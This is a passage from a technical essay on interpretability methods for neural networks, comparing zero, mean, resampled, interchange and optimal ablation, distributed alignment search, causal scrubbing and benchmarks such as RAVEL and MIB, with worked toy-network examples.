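*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) analyzes this situation by adding a set of allowed states to a causal model. In one example, a model records a patient's temperature of 35°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and heatstroke occurs at 40°C (104°F). If the Fahrenheit variable is set to 104 while the Celsius variable stays at 35, the result is not an allowed state. Under the paper's definition, any claim about what would follow is then true, including the claim that the patient doesn't get heatstroke.

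They also define a stronger kind of claim, which is true only if at least one allowed state fits it. F fails this version in the correlated network, because no allowed state has F = 2 and B = 3. But a researcher learns no more about how F works from this failure than from the vacuous pass. The sensible conclusion is that F can't be tested separately from B under this restriction.

Beckers and colleagues solve the thermometer problem by disconnecting the Celsius variable from its usual cause, so that it moves with the Fahrenheit one. The patient then reaches 40°C and gets heatstroke. This is clearly right for two descriptions of one temperature. If B moved with F in the same way, the state (0, 3) would become (2, 1), and y₂ would fall from 3 to 1. The state (2, 1) is ordinary for the network, but the experiment would have changed both features.

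So it matters whether F and B are distinct. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) discusses the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. Nobody can change one of these alone, so it is unclear what would count as an intervention on exercise. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, proposes that variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect if each can take any of its possible values alongside any values of the others. A combination counts as possible unless logic, mathematics or the meanings of the variables rule it out, even if the system's usual causal behaviour would never produce it.

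F and B meet this condition, since an experimenter can write 2 and 3 into the network at will. Woodward's own example is the voltage clamp, which physiologists used to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen level, whatever the cell's ion channels were doing. The physiologists learned how voltage affects the channels by breaking the normal connection between them. This is a good reason not to dismiss an experiment merely because it separates things that usually go together.

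But a forced combination can also mislead, as an example from Grant and colleagues shows. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel. On the state (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1. Copying only h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) makes y equal −1, which flips a decision based on its sign. Copying h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1. A researcher who tested h₂ alone might conclude that it normally drives the decision, when the pair has no effect on real inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

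### Recoding a feature

Another weakness of the zero and mean tests, unrelated to correlation, is that their results can change when a researcher describes the same feature with different numbers.

In the low-value network, replace F with G = F − 1 and let the next layer add the 1 back:

y₁ = G + 1
y₂ = B + 5·ReLU(−G)

This network gives the same outputs as before on every input. G is 0 where F was 1 and 2 where F was 3. Zero ablation now sets G to 0, which corresponds to F = 1. The side term is then 0, so the feature passes the zero test it failed before.

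*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses this kind of compensation. It adds a constant to every input of a network and cancels the change by adjusting the first layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result. The adjusted network, given the shifted inputs, has the same first-layer activations and makes the same predictions as the original network given the original inputs.

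Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change whether it passes the mean-ablation test, because the mean shifts by the same amount, but a nonlinear recoding can. In the gap network, let G = F³, and let the next layer take the cube root before doing anything else. G is 0 or 64, so its mean is 32. The cube root of 32 is about 3.17, which lies outside the bump between 1 and 3, so the side term is 0 and the feature now passes the mean test it failed before.

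The researcher doesn't need to rebuild the network for either example, because an alignment map can do the recoding. If g is any invertible recoding, the tests insert these values of F:

zero ablation: g⁻¹(0)
mean ablation: g⁻¹(average of g(F))
interchange intervention: g⁻¹(g(F on the source input)) = F on the source input

Adding a constant to a feature can make zero ablation insert any value. In the gap network, a suitable nonlinear recoding can make mean ablation insert any value strictly between 0 and 4. Recoding can't change whether a feature counts as modular under interchange interventions, because the recoding cancels out. It can't change the result under arbitrary values either, because trying every value of the recoded feature G means trying every value of the original feature F.

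Similarly, setting a room's temperature to zero gives a different result in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, while setting it to yesterday's noon temperature gives the same result in both.

The distance between zero and a unit's mean activation can affect the results of ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at about 0.99 or higher in five language models whose mean activations were near zero, but only at 0.54 in GPT-2, whose means were often not near zero.

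This is an argument against using zero or the mean to define modularity. If modularity is supposed to be a property of a network's computation, two descriptions of the same computation should give the same verdict. A researcher who wants to keep these tests has to explain why one coding is the right one, which is sometimes possible. For example, in a transformer, the design behind most language models, components add their outputs to a running total, so setting an output to zero removes that component's contribution. But removing a contribution isn't the same as putting the component in a neutral state, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) states that a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

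Requiring verdicts to stay the same under recoding can rule out some definitions, but it doesn't show that either of the remaining tests is right. The interchange and arbitrary-value tests each give the same verdicts after recoding, yet they disagree with each other about the low-value and gap networks. A definition that counted every feature as modular would also give the same verdicts after recoding.

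### What stays fixed

Recoding is guaranteed to leave interchange verdicts unchanged only if the researcher recodes one feature and leaves the others alone. We can also describe the low-value network with F and the total T = F + B instead of F and B. The new pair carries the same information, and F keeps its original value on every input.

Suppose the base input has F = 1 and B = 5, so that T = 6 and y₂ = 5. A source input supplies F = 3. If B stays fixed, y₂ remains 5 and F passes. If T stays fixed, B must fall to 3, y₂ falls with it, and F fails, even though the inserted value is the same. Raising total cholesterol is similarly ambiguous, since the result depends on which type stays fixed.

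The choice of which variable to hold fixed also affects which states an intervention produces. In the correlated network, T is 3 on every real input, so swapping F while holding T fixed produces only the two realized states, (0, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping F while holding B fixed produces unrealized states. F still fails when T is held fixed, because y₂ is now 3 − F. But if the researcher changes the hypothesis to say that F controls both outputs, with y₂ = 3 − F, then F passes when set to any real number.

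So a researcher has to specify the other coordinates as well as the value set before asking whether F is modular. The choice of coordinates can lead to mistakes even when all the inserted values are real. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear alignment map that mixes a direction recording the gender of a sentence's subject with another controlling whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the mixed coordinate can make gender appear to control the verb, even in a model that never uses gender to choose the verb's form.

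## Interchange and resampled values

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual argument for interchange interventions, that they only set a feature to values the network would actually produce. Whether this keeps the experiment close to normal operation depends on how the value is recorded, which inputs it comes from, and the activations around it after the swap.

### The procedure

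One intervention needs a run on the source and a run on the base. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the hierarchical equality network, which outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. To test the neurons for Y₂, which is true when the last two shapes match, a researcher takes these steps:

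1. Run the network on the source and store the activations of the four Y₂ neurons.
2. Run the network on the base up to the layer that contains those neurons.
3. Overwrite the four neurons with the stored values and leave the rest of the layer alone.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the output.
5. Make the same change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The last two shapes match in the source, so the algorithm's Y₂ changes from false to true. Y₁ is already true on the base, so the algorithm now outputs true, and so does the network. Both inputs give false when run normally, so the network can't have passed by repeating its answer to either one.

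Resample ablation uses the first four steps with a randomly drawn source, but the researcher predicts a different result. They hypothesize that the component doesn't matter for the task, so replacing it should leave performance unchanged.

### Directions and subspaces

A feature that is spread over many neurons needs a distributed interchange intervention, which swaps part of a vector in a new coordinate system. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use a simple formula for this:

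a_new = a_base + R(Rᵀa_source − Rᵀa_base)

The columns of the matrix R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the feature's subspace. Multiplying by Rᵀ gives a vector's coordinates in that subspace, and multiplying by R turns the coordinates back into activations. The formula replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation, and leaves the part perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

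For example, the two tilted neurons from the first section store two bits after a rotation by 20 degrees, and the direction for the first bit is (0.94, −0.34). On the base input (1, 1), the activations are (1.28, 0.60), and the coordinate along this direction is 1. On the source input (0, 0), the coordinate is 0. The formula therefore subtracts the direction once from the base activations, which gives (0.34, 0.94). These are the activations for the input (0, 1), so only the first bit has changed.

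The same method works for several features at once, each with its own source, as long as their subspaces don't overlap. It also works with a curved alignment map in place of the rotation.

### Values that arise only under other interventions

In a recursive interchange intervention, the value comes from a run that also has interventions. Geiger and colleagues assign depth 0 to ordinary interchange interventions, depth 1 to those that use a value recorded during a run with depth-0 interventions, and so on.

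Path patching tests the connection between two components. The researcher runs the network on the base with the earlier component set to its value on the source, freezes chosen components in between at their base values, and records what the later component computes. The researcher then runs the network on the base again and sets only the later component to the recorded value. That value comes from a mixture of two inputs, and there may be no single input that produces it. The value K = 6 in the divisibility network arose this way.

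So "realized" becomes a matter of degree. A value may occur on an input, only after one round of swaps, or only after several, and a definition has to set a limit. Geiger and colleagues' alignment allows only values that inputs produce, while Sutter and colleagues' input-restricted interventions allow any number of rounds.

A value's depth describes how it was produced, not how unusual it is. For example, the adding network outputs 14 after a swap, but it also outputs 14 on some ordinary inputs.

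### How DAS learns a rotation

So far, the researcher has had to know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training R on the interventions themselves. The researcher draws a base and a source, and uses the algorithm to work out the correct answer c after the swap. The network then runs with the matching distributed interchange. The training loss over N such pairs is

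L(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | base, source, R),

where p is the probability that the network gives to c after the intervention. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower this loss, while the network's own weights stay frozen. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. They tested four algorithms that would solve the task. One checks the price against one bound, another checks it against both, a third measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the bounds, and the last passes both bounds along as a single variable.

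For the two algorithms with boundary checks, accuracy under intervention reached or exceeded the model's own 85 percent. It can exceed 85 percent because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state for answering. For the other two algorithms, accuracy peaked at about 72 percent, only modestly above the 60 percent or so that a random rotation scored. On the boundary algorithms, a random rotation scored about 50 percent. Many swaps aren't supposed to change the answer, so a feature can score well even if it has little effect on the output.

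In the original DAS, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions for each feature. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS learns this number, using a mask between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate. A coordinate with a mask of 0.5 gets half its value from the base and half from the source. This blend needn't be a realized value. In the gap network from the previous section, where F is 0 or 4, an equal blend of the two would be 2, where the side term peaks. Wu and colleagues sharpen the masks during training and round them to 0 or 1 for the final test, so the reported scores come from unblended swaps, but the search for the rotation uses blended values.

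Feucht and colleagues used DAS to trace how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" One swap copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", so the model should then answer December. These swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after it, their accuracy fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the final answer began to work almost perfectly. Feucht and colleagues infer that the model combines the month and the offset at this point. The sharp change is better evidence than a single high score, because DAS had the same freedom to fit a subspace on both sides of the block.

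### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) extends resampling to a whole network. A researcher hypothesizes which parts of the network compute which variables. The method then replaces every activation that, if the hypothesis is right, can be replaced without harming the network's performance.

In one of their examples, a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree on A's variable because both start with a number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other, and C's activation can come from any input. A also shouldn't depend on the second or third number, so the method takes those from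 another random input when computing A.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at every step. It then compares the network's average loss, a measure of its errors, with the loss before scrubbing. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be about the same.

Redwood Research preferred resampling to constants because researchers who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. They must mean this rather than the stronger claim that the network never reads the activations, since inserting enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. The network may still rely on the activations' usual range and spread. Resampling keeps that distribution and breaks only the activations' connection with the current input.

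Redwood Research raises three objections to zero and mean ablation. Both can put the network in unusual states for no principled reason, and both can raise or lower measured performance unpredictably. If a model gives higher answers when a component is set to its mean, mean ablation will seem to help on data where the model's answers are usually too low and to hurt where they are usually too high. Both methods also remove variation that the network may depend on. If a network trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes components during training, has learned to use a backup whenever a certain component is zero, zero ablation would switch on the backup and make the component look useless. Resampling would leave the backup off and show how much performance drops without the component's normal input.

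However, a resampled value carries information about a different input and can push the network towards that input's answer. When performance drops, the researcher therefore can't tell from the drop alone whether the network lost information it needed or was affected by information from the other input.

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They measured performance on a scale where 100 percent is the original loss and 0 percent is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of their hypothesis recovered 88 and 84 percent of performance. The full version, which allows more replacements and combines activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, recovered 72 percent. They conclude that the hypothesis is subtly wrong. That conclusion follows if the hypothesis includes the claim that the network needs none of the correlations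 that scrubbing destroys. It is less clear that they misidentified what each component represents. For induction, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, their first hypothesis recovered 35 percent and a revised one recovered 86 percent.

A false hypothesis can also pass. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. In one test, a program adds four digits in a fixed order, and there are 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Scrubbing gives the correct order an error of 0, and the error grows as the hypothesized order gets further from the correct one. But in other tests, replacements improve some answers and worsen others by the same amount, so the average loss stays the same and a wrong hypothesis passes. Checking the worst allowed replacement instead of the average would catch these cases.

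### RAVEL and MIB

Causal scrubbing mostly tests whether replacements leave performance unchanged. A modular feature also has to change the right behaviour when someone sets it. RAVEL, Huang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, tests both requirements. A language model answers questions about attributes of cities and other entities, and interpretability methods have to find a separate feature for each attribute.

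Suppose the base prompt is about Paris, the source prompt is about Tokyo, and the researcher replaces the base prompt's country feature with the source's. The model should then answer Japan when asked for the country, but still answer Europe when asked for the continent. RAVEL's Cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to the source's value, and its Isolate score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged.

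To pass both tests, the model has to handle a city that is in both Japan and Europe. Each value is realized, but no city has both, so features score better on RAVEL if they work in unrealized states. A model that worked out the continent from the country would fail the Isolate test even if the researcher had found its country feature exactly. The error would then be the assumption that the model stores the two attributes separately.

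MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes the cities part of RAVEL, along with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues fix the source inputs for each base so that everyone runs the same interventions, and they exclude cases where the model answers the base or a source incorrectly. In the part of MIB on features, a method has to find the features that play the role of a given variable in an algorithm.

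The table gives the percentage of interventions that worked in Llama-3.1 8B, at each method's best layer. The variables are, in order, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question, the carried 1 in addition, and three attributes of cities. Principal components are perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

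| Method | Answer position | Carried 1 | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 84 | 65 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 82 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 83 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 67 | 55 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 72 | 45 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS does best in every column. This did not surprise Mueller and colleagues, because DAS is the only method that learns its features from the algorithm being tested. Sparse autoencoders do no better than plain neurons.

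The bottom row shows that using activations from real inputs isn't enough for modularity. Swapping the whole vector inserts one that a real input produced, but that vector carries the country, continent and language together. In MIB, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute the researcher means to change and half ask about another, so a whole-vector swap tends to be right on the first half and wrong on the second. Its scores of 53 to 62 percent are close to the 50 percent this pattern would produce.

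### The pool of source inputs

Interchange scores also depend on which inputs can serve as sources. In MIB's addition task, the base 17 + 25 carries a 1 and the source 30 + 47 doesn't, so swapping the carried digit should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. But in about half of randomly chosen pairs, base and source agree on whether to carry. The answer shouldn't change for those pairs, so even a feature that has no effect on the model passes.

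Mueller and colleagues therefore add pairs that always require a change, such as the base 17 + 75 and the source 11 + 71. The useless feature would score about 50 percent on random pairs, 0 percent on the new pairs, and 25 percent on an equal mixture of the two.

But the new pairs don't rule out a swap that copies everything from the source. Without the carried 1, the answer to 17 + 75 should become 82, which is also the sum of the source, 11 + 71, so this swap would pass. It fails on random pairs, because copying everything from 30 + 47 gives 77, not 32, so each pool rules out a bad feature that the other accepts.

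Sources for the multiple-choice task must be chosen with similar care. Suppose the base and the source both label their options A to D, and the source's right answer is in second place. Swapping in the answer's position and swapping in its letter should then both give B. Mueller and colleagues separate the two by including sources with different letters. If the source's second option is labeled R, swapping in the position should still give B, while swapping in the letter should give R.

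Some hypotheses can't be tested with a given pool. Causal scrubbing needs another input that agrees on the relevant variable, and Redwood Research points out that a large collection of web text may contain only one passage with a particular name in several exact positions. Two features that always occur together in the data also allow the same replacements, so the method can't tell them apart. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example with two numbers from 1 to 9. Checking whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁ always gives the same answer as checking whether x₀ is greater than x₁. But if the pool included x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 1, the first check would give true and the second false.

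A wider pool can also reveal things that a narrower one, such as one restricted to correctly answered questions, would miss. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap made it output the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") in 63 percent of interventions. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

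In the same experiment, copying the sum from "six months after August" made the model more likely to answer 14, as expected, but also 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit to calculate months, so the copied activations may not specify one. The copied value occurred on a real input, but it left out information that the new context needed.

### Why realized values still leave the data

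In the example of a Japanese city in Europe, geography links the two attributes, country and continent. Grant and colleagues show that swaps can create states that don't occur naturally even when the natural activations form a simple, solid shape.

Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take a source on the right edge, at c + (r, 0), and a base on the top edge, at c + (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives c + (r, r). By Pythagoras, its distance from the centre is

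√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r,

which is outside the disc. Both coordinates have values that occur naturally, but they never occur together.

This proves only that some swaps leave the disc. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher picks the base and source at random, the probability of leaving it is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9 percent. But using more sources can take the activations further out. In a d-dimensional ball of radius r, copying each coordinate from a different source can produce a point at distance r√d from the center. For vectors with 4,096 entries, as in Alpaca, that is 64 times the radius in the worst case.

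Grant and colleagues extend the result to other shapes using their theorem from the previous section, that swaps always stay within the data only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs. If the shape is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, each coordinate's values must form an unbroken interval, and all the combinations together make a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, such as an ellipse or a tilted rectangle, some swap produces a point outside the shape. Shapes that aren't convex don't have to be boxes for swaps to stay inside them. For example, any swap between the four points (0, 1), (0, 3), (4, 1) and (4, 3) gives one of the four.

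The choice of coordinates also matters. A rotation can solve the problem for a tilted rectangle by lining it up with the axes, but it doesn't help with a disc, which keeps the same shape when rotated. A curved map can help by describing each point by its distance and angle from the centre, since swapping either value always gives another point in the disc. DAS with a rotation can't learn such a map.

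Grant and colleagues also tested whether three common methods produce departures from natural activations in language models. For mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, they used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 reconstructed vectors from one layer of the same model with natural ones. For DAS, they used 1,000 vectors from Wu and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca.

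They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between natural vectors and the natural vectors that the interventions were meant to imitate. In all three cases, the altered vectors were further than this from the natural ones.

Of the three methods, only DAS inserts values taken from source inputs. Mean-difference patching adds a constant, and an autoencoder's reconstruction is inexact even without a swap. The DAS result is therefore the direct evidence that interchange interventions can produce activations outside the natural distribution in a large model. Grant and colleagues don't take this to mean that Wu and colleagues' conclusions about Alpaca are wrong, because the distance between whole vectors includes differences that later layers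 may ignore.

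## Mean and zero values

An activation taken from another input always carries information about that input. Mean and zero ablation avoid this by inserting the same value on every input, so the feature carries no information about which input the network is processing. Mean and zero ablation differ in what else they remove.

### What each constant removes

We can write any feature as its average plus its departure from the average:

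F = μ + (F − μ)

Mean ablation removes a feature's variation across inputs but keeps its average contribution, while zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation therefore tests whether behaviour depends on the feature varying from input to input, and zero ablation tests whether it depends on the feature contributing at all. For example, if a component adds between 3 and 5 to some later quantity, and 4 on average, mean ablation changes that quantity by at most 1, but zero ablation lowers it by at least 3.

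*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example where we know exactly what the network does. The network is a tiny model produced by Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformers. It reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are x. One connection matters only because it carries the position of each character. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling the connection from another string changes nothing, and replacing it with a mean taken separately at each position would also change nothing. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information.

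An earlier comparison of methods for finding such connections included this one in the correct set because the model depends on it under zero ablation. But the methods searched by resampling, so they seemed to miss connections. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct set, and made all the methods ablate single connections, all three methods found the set perfectly.

### Where the mean falls

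As the gap network showed, the mean of a two-valued feature depends on the dataset and is usually a value that the feature never takes. A researcher could also take a separate mean for each class. Suppose a feature averages 6 on French text and 2 on English text. Setting it to the mean for each language removes only the variation within that language and keeps all the feature's information about which language the text is in. So a network that relies heavily on this feature to determine its output language could still work normally under class-mean ablation.

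Prompts of different lengths raise a similar problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) averages activations separately at each position. Only the longest prompt reaches the final position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation, and replacing the activation with the mean would change nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

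### Circuits that pass with one value and fail with another

A circuit is a set of components and connections hypothesized to perform some task. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure.

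A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that when the components outside the circuit were set to their mean activations over similar sentences with three unrelated names, the model kept 87 percent of the gap between its scores for the right and wrong names.

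Miller and colleagues found that this percentage rose as they averaged over more sentences, and fell when they used activations from single sentences instead of means. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100 percent, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The results also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

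The difference was larger for a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a language model that can recall which sport a famous athlete plays. The score is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right sport highest among football, baseball and basketball. It was 0 with resampled activations and much higher with means.

The circuit may still contain information about the sport despite that 0, because the source prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled components pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose the circuit adds 1 point to the right sport, and the rest of the model normally adds 2 points to whichever sport it has information about. With mean values, the rest adds about the same to all three sports, and the right one wins by 1 point. With resampling, a wrong sport wins by 2 points to 1. The same circuit would therefore score 100 percent with mean values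 and 0 with resampling.

The two tests also have different baselines. Miller and colleagues found that the model was right about a third of the time, the same as random guessing, when they set all of it to its means, and never right when they resampled all of it. They don't think the score of 0 refutes the original work on the circuit, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs to answer.

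A third circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model, also did much better with mean activations than with resampled ones when single connections were ablated.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information the network uses. Spoofing inserts a value that makes the network treat the input as a different one, or puts it in a state that never arose in training. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one.

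To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they look for the best constant:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(N(x; A ← a), N(x)) over inputs x

Here A is the component, N(x) is the network's normal output, and L measures how far the ablated output is from N(x). They call setting A to a* optimal ablation. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues use the same approach in MIB, taking at most 1,000 steps and stopping early if the validation loss stops falling.

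Zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage than a*, the constant that does the least damage. Zero and the mean are among the constants searched to find it. The damage from resampling is the average of the damage done by each value it inserts, so it can't be lower than the damage done by the least harmful of those values.

Li and Janson tested all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. The table includes a counterfactual method that takes each activation from the same sentence with different names. The loss gap is the change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

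| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, resampling nearly six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. The optimal gap must mathematically be the smallest, but the others need not be so much larger. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage in earlier measurements came from spoofing. The last column gives some independent support for this. The counterfactual method changes only the names, so it should spoof less than ordinary resampling, and optimal ablation gives the ranking of components closest to that method's.

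These results are from 2024 and come from one small model, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the method has limits. If a component always carries strong, exact information, it may have no neutral value. The best constant could also activate mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

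Optimal ablation also has a drawback as a test of modularity, which the gap network shows. Its outputs are y₁ = F and y₂ = B plus a side term that peaks at F = 2. If we measure damage by the squared errors in the two outputs, a constant v does average damage of

(v − 2)² + 4 + 25·ReLU(1 − |v − 2|)².

The first two terms are the error in y₁, and the last is the error in y₂. Setting F to its mean causes damage of 29, while zero ablation and resampling each cause damage of 8. The minimum is about 4.96, at v ≈ 1.04 and v ≈ 2.96, where the side term adds only about 0.19 to y₂ instead of 5. Optimal ablation finds a value at which the side effect almost disappears. This helps show that a network can do without a component, but a researcher using it to check whether setting F disturbs y₂ would miss the problem.

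Without the side term, the best constant would be the mean, 2. More generally, Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear in the component, its coefficients don't depend on the component's value, and the loss is squared error. So mean ablation is easiest to defend where the rest of the network is roughly linear.

### Zero for heads and zero for latents

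Whether zero is a natural value depends on the kind of unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as

a = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and e is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to capture. Each z is the activation of one latent, the usual name for an SAE's features. Training keeps most latents at exactly 0 on any one token (a word or part of a word).

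Zero has no special status for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, because recoding can move zero anywhere. An attention head's output is also rarely exactly zero. But a latent is usually at zero, so zero ablation sets it to its most common value, while mean ablation may set it to a value it rarely or never takes.

If a latent has activation 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean activation is 0.1. Zero ablation changes its activation only on that one token. Mean ablation changes it on all of them, lowering it by 9.9 on that token and raising it by 0.1 on the other 99.

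Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found this difference in a study of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In 213 of the 756 latent-task pairs they examined, zeroing the latent had a noticeable estimated effect on the answer even though the latent never fired on the prompt's last token. Zero ablation didn't change the activations at that token, but mean ablation did, because they averaged over all the task's prompts and positions. A separate mean for the last position would have been close to zero for these latents, and the two methods would have nearly agreed there.

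Zero is an unusual value for *dense* latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these latents reflect something real in the model. A new SAE trained on activations with the dense latents' subspace removed had far fewer dense latents, and longer training didn't reduce their number. Researchers should therefore check how often a latent fires before treating zero as its normal value.

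In a 2026 experiment, zeroing an attention head and setting it to its mean gave very different results. A researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and chose a latent that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 in that layer, L12H3, lowered the latent's activation by 57 percent, which suggested that this one head drives the latent. But setting the head to its mean raised the activation by 7 percent, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14 percent under mean ablation.

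The researcher's explanation is that the head never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so the rest of the network reacts unpredictably to a zero. Another possibility is that the head makes a large but constant contribution. If it added 4 on every prompt to a latent that would otherwise be at 3, zeroing it would lower the latent from 7 to 3, a fall of 57 percent, and mean ablation would have no effect. Reducing the head's output in small steps could help distinguish the explanations, since a constant contribution should shrink in proportion. Under either explanation, the 57 percent is not evidence that the head passes the latent information about when a phrase has repeated.

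The percentages come from a single run on one layer of one model. The two constants sometimes give similar results. When the researcher ablated head 6, a different latent in the same SAE fell by about 30 percent with either constant.

### What zeroing a latent leaves behind

Zeroing a latent doesn't necessarily remove the concept it represents. One reason is the reconstruction error e. If a researcher zeroes a latent and passes on only the SAE's reconstruction, the network also loses e, and any damage may come from that loss. Guo and colleagues therefore keep e, so zeroing latent j only changes a to a − zⱼdⱼ.

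But the error e may contain information about the concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict a large part of the error, so the error isn't just random noise. A researcher has to choose between removing too much and possibly leaving some of the concept in place.

Other latents can also carry the concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent in a Gemma model that seems to detect words beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and ablating it had a far larger effect on the token than ablating any other latent. Zeroing the S latent on "short" would do nothing, although the model still has the information about the first letter.

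The size of the intervention varies too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because, unlike adding a multiple of a direction, it has no strength to tune. But zeroing removes zⱼdⱼ, which is larger when the latent is strongly active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports a median change of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most common tenth.

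This difference reversed one of its comparisons. The rarest latents in a trained SAE had about 0.68 times the effect of a matched group from a random dictionary. Dividing each effect by the size of the change raised the ratio to 1.69. So under zero ablation, one latent may have a larger effect than another only because it was more active.

### What a pass or a fail shows

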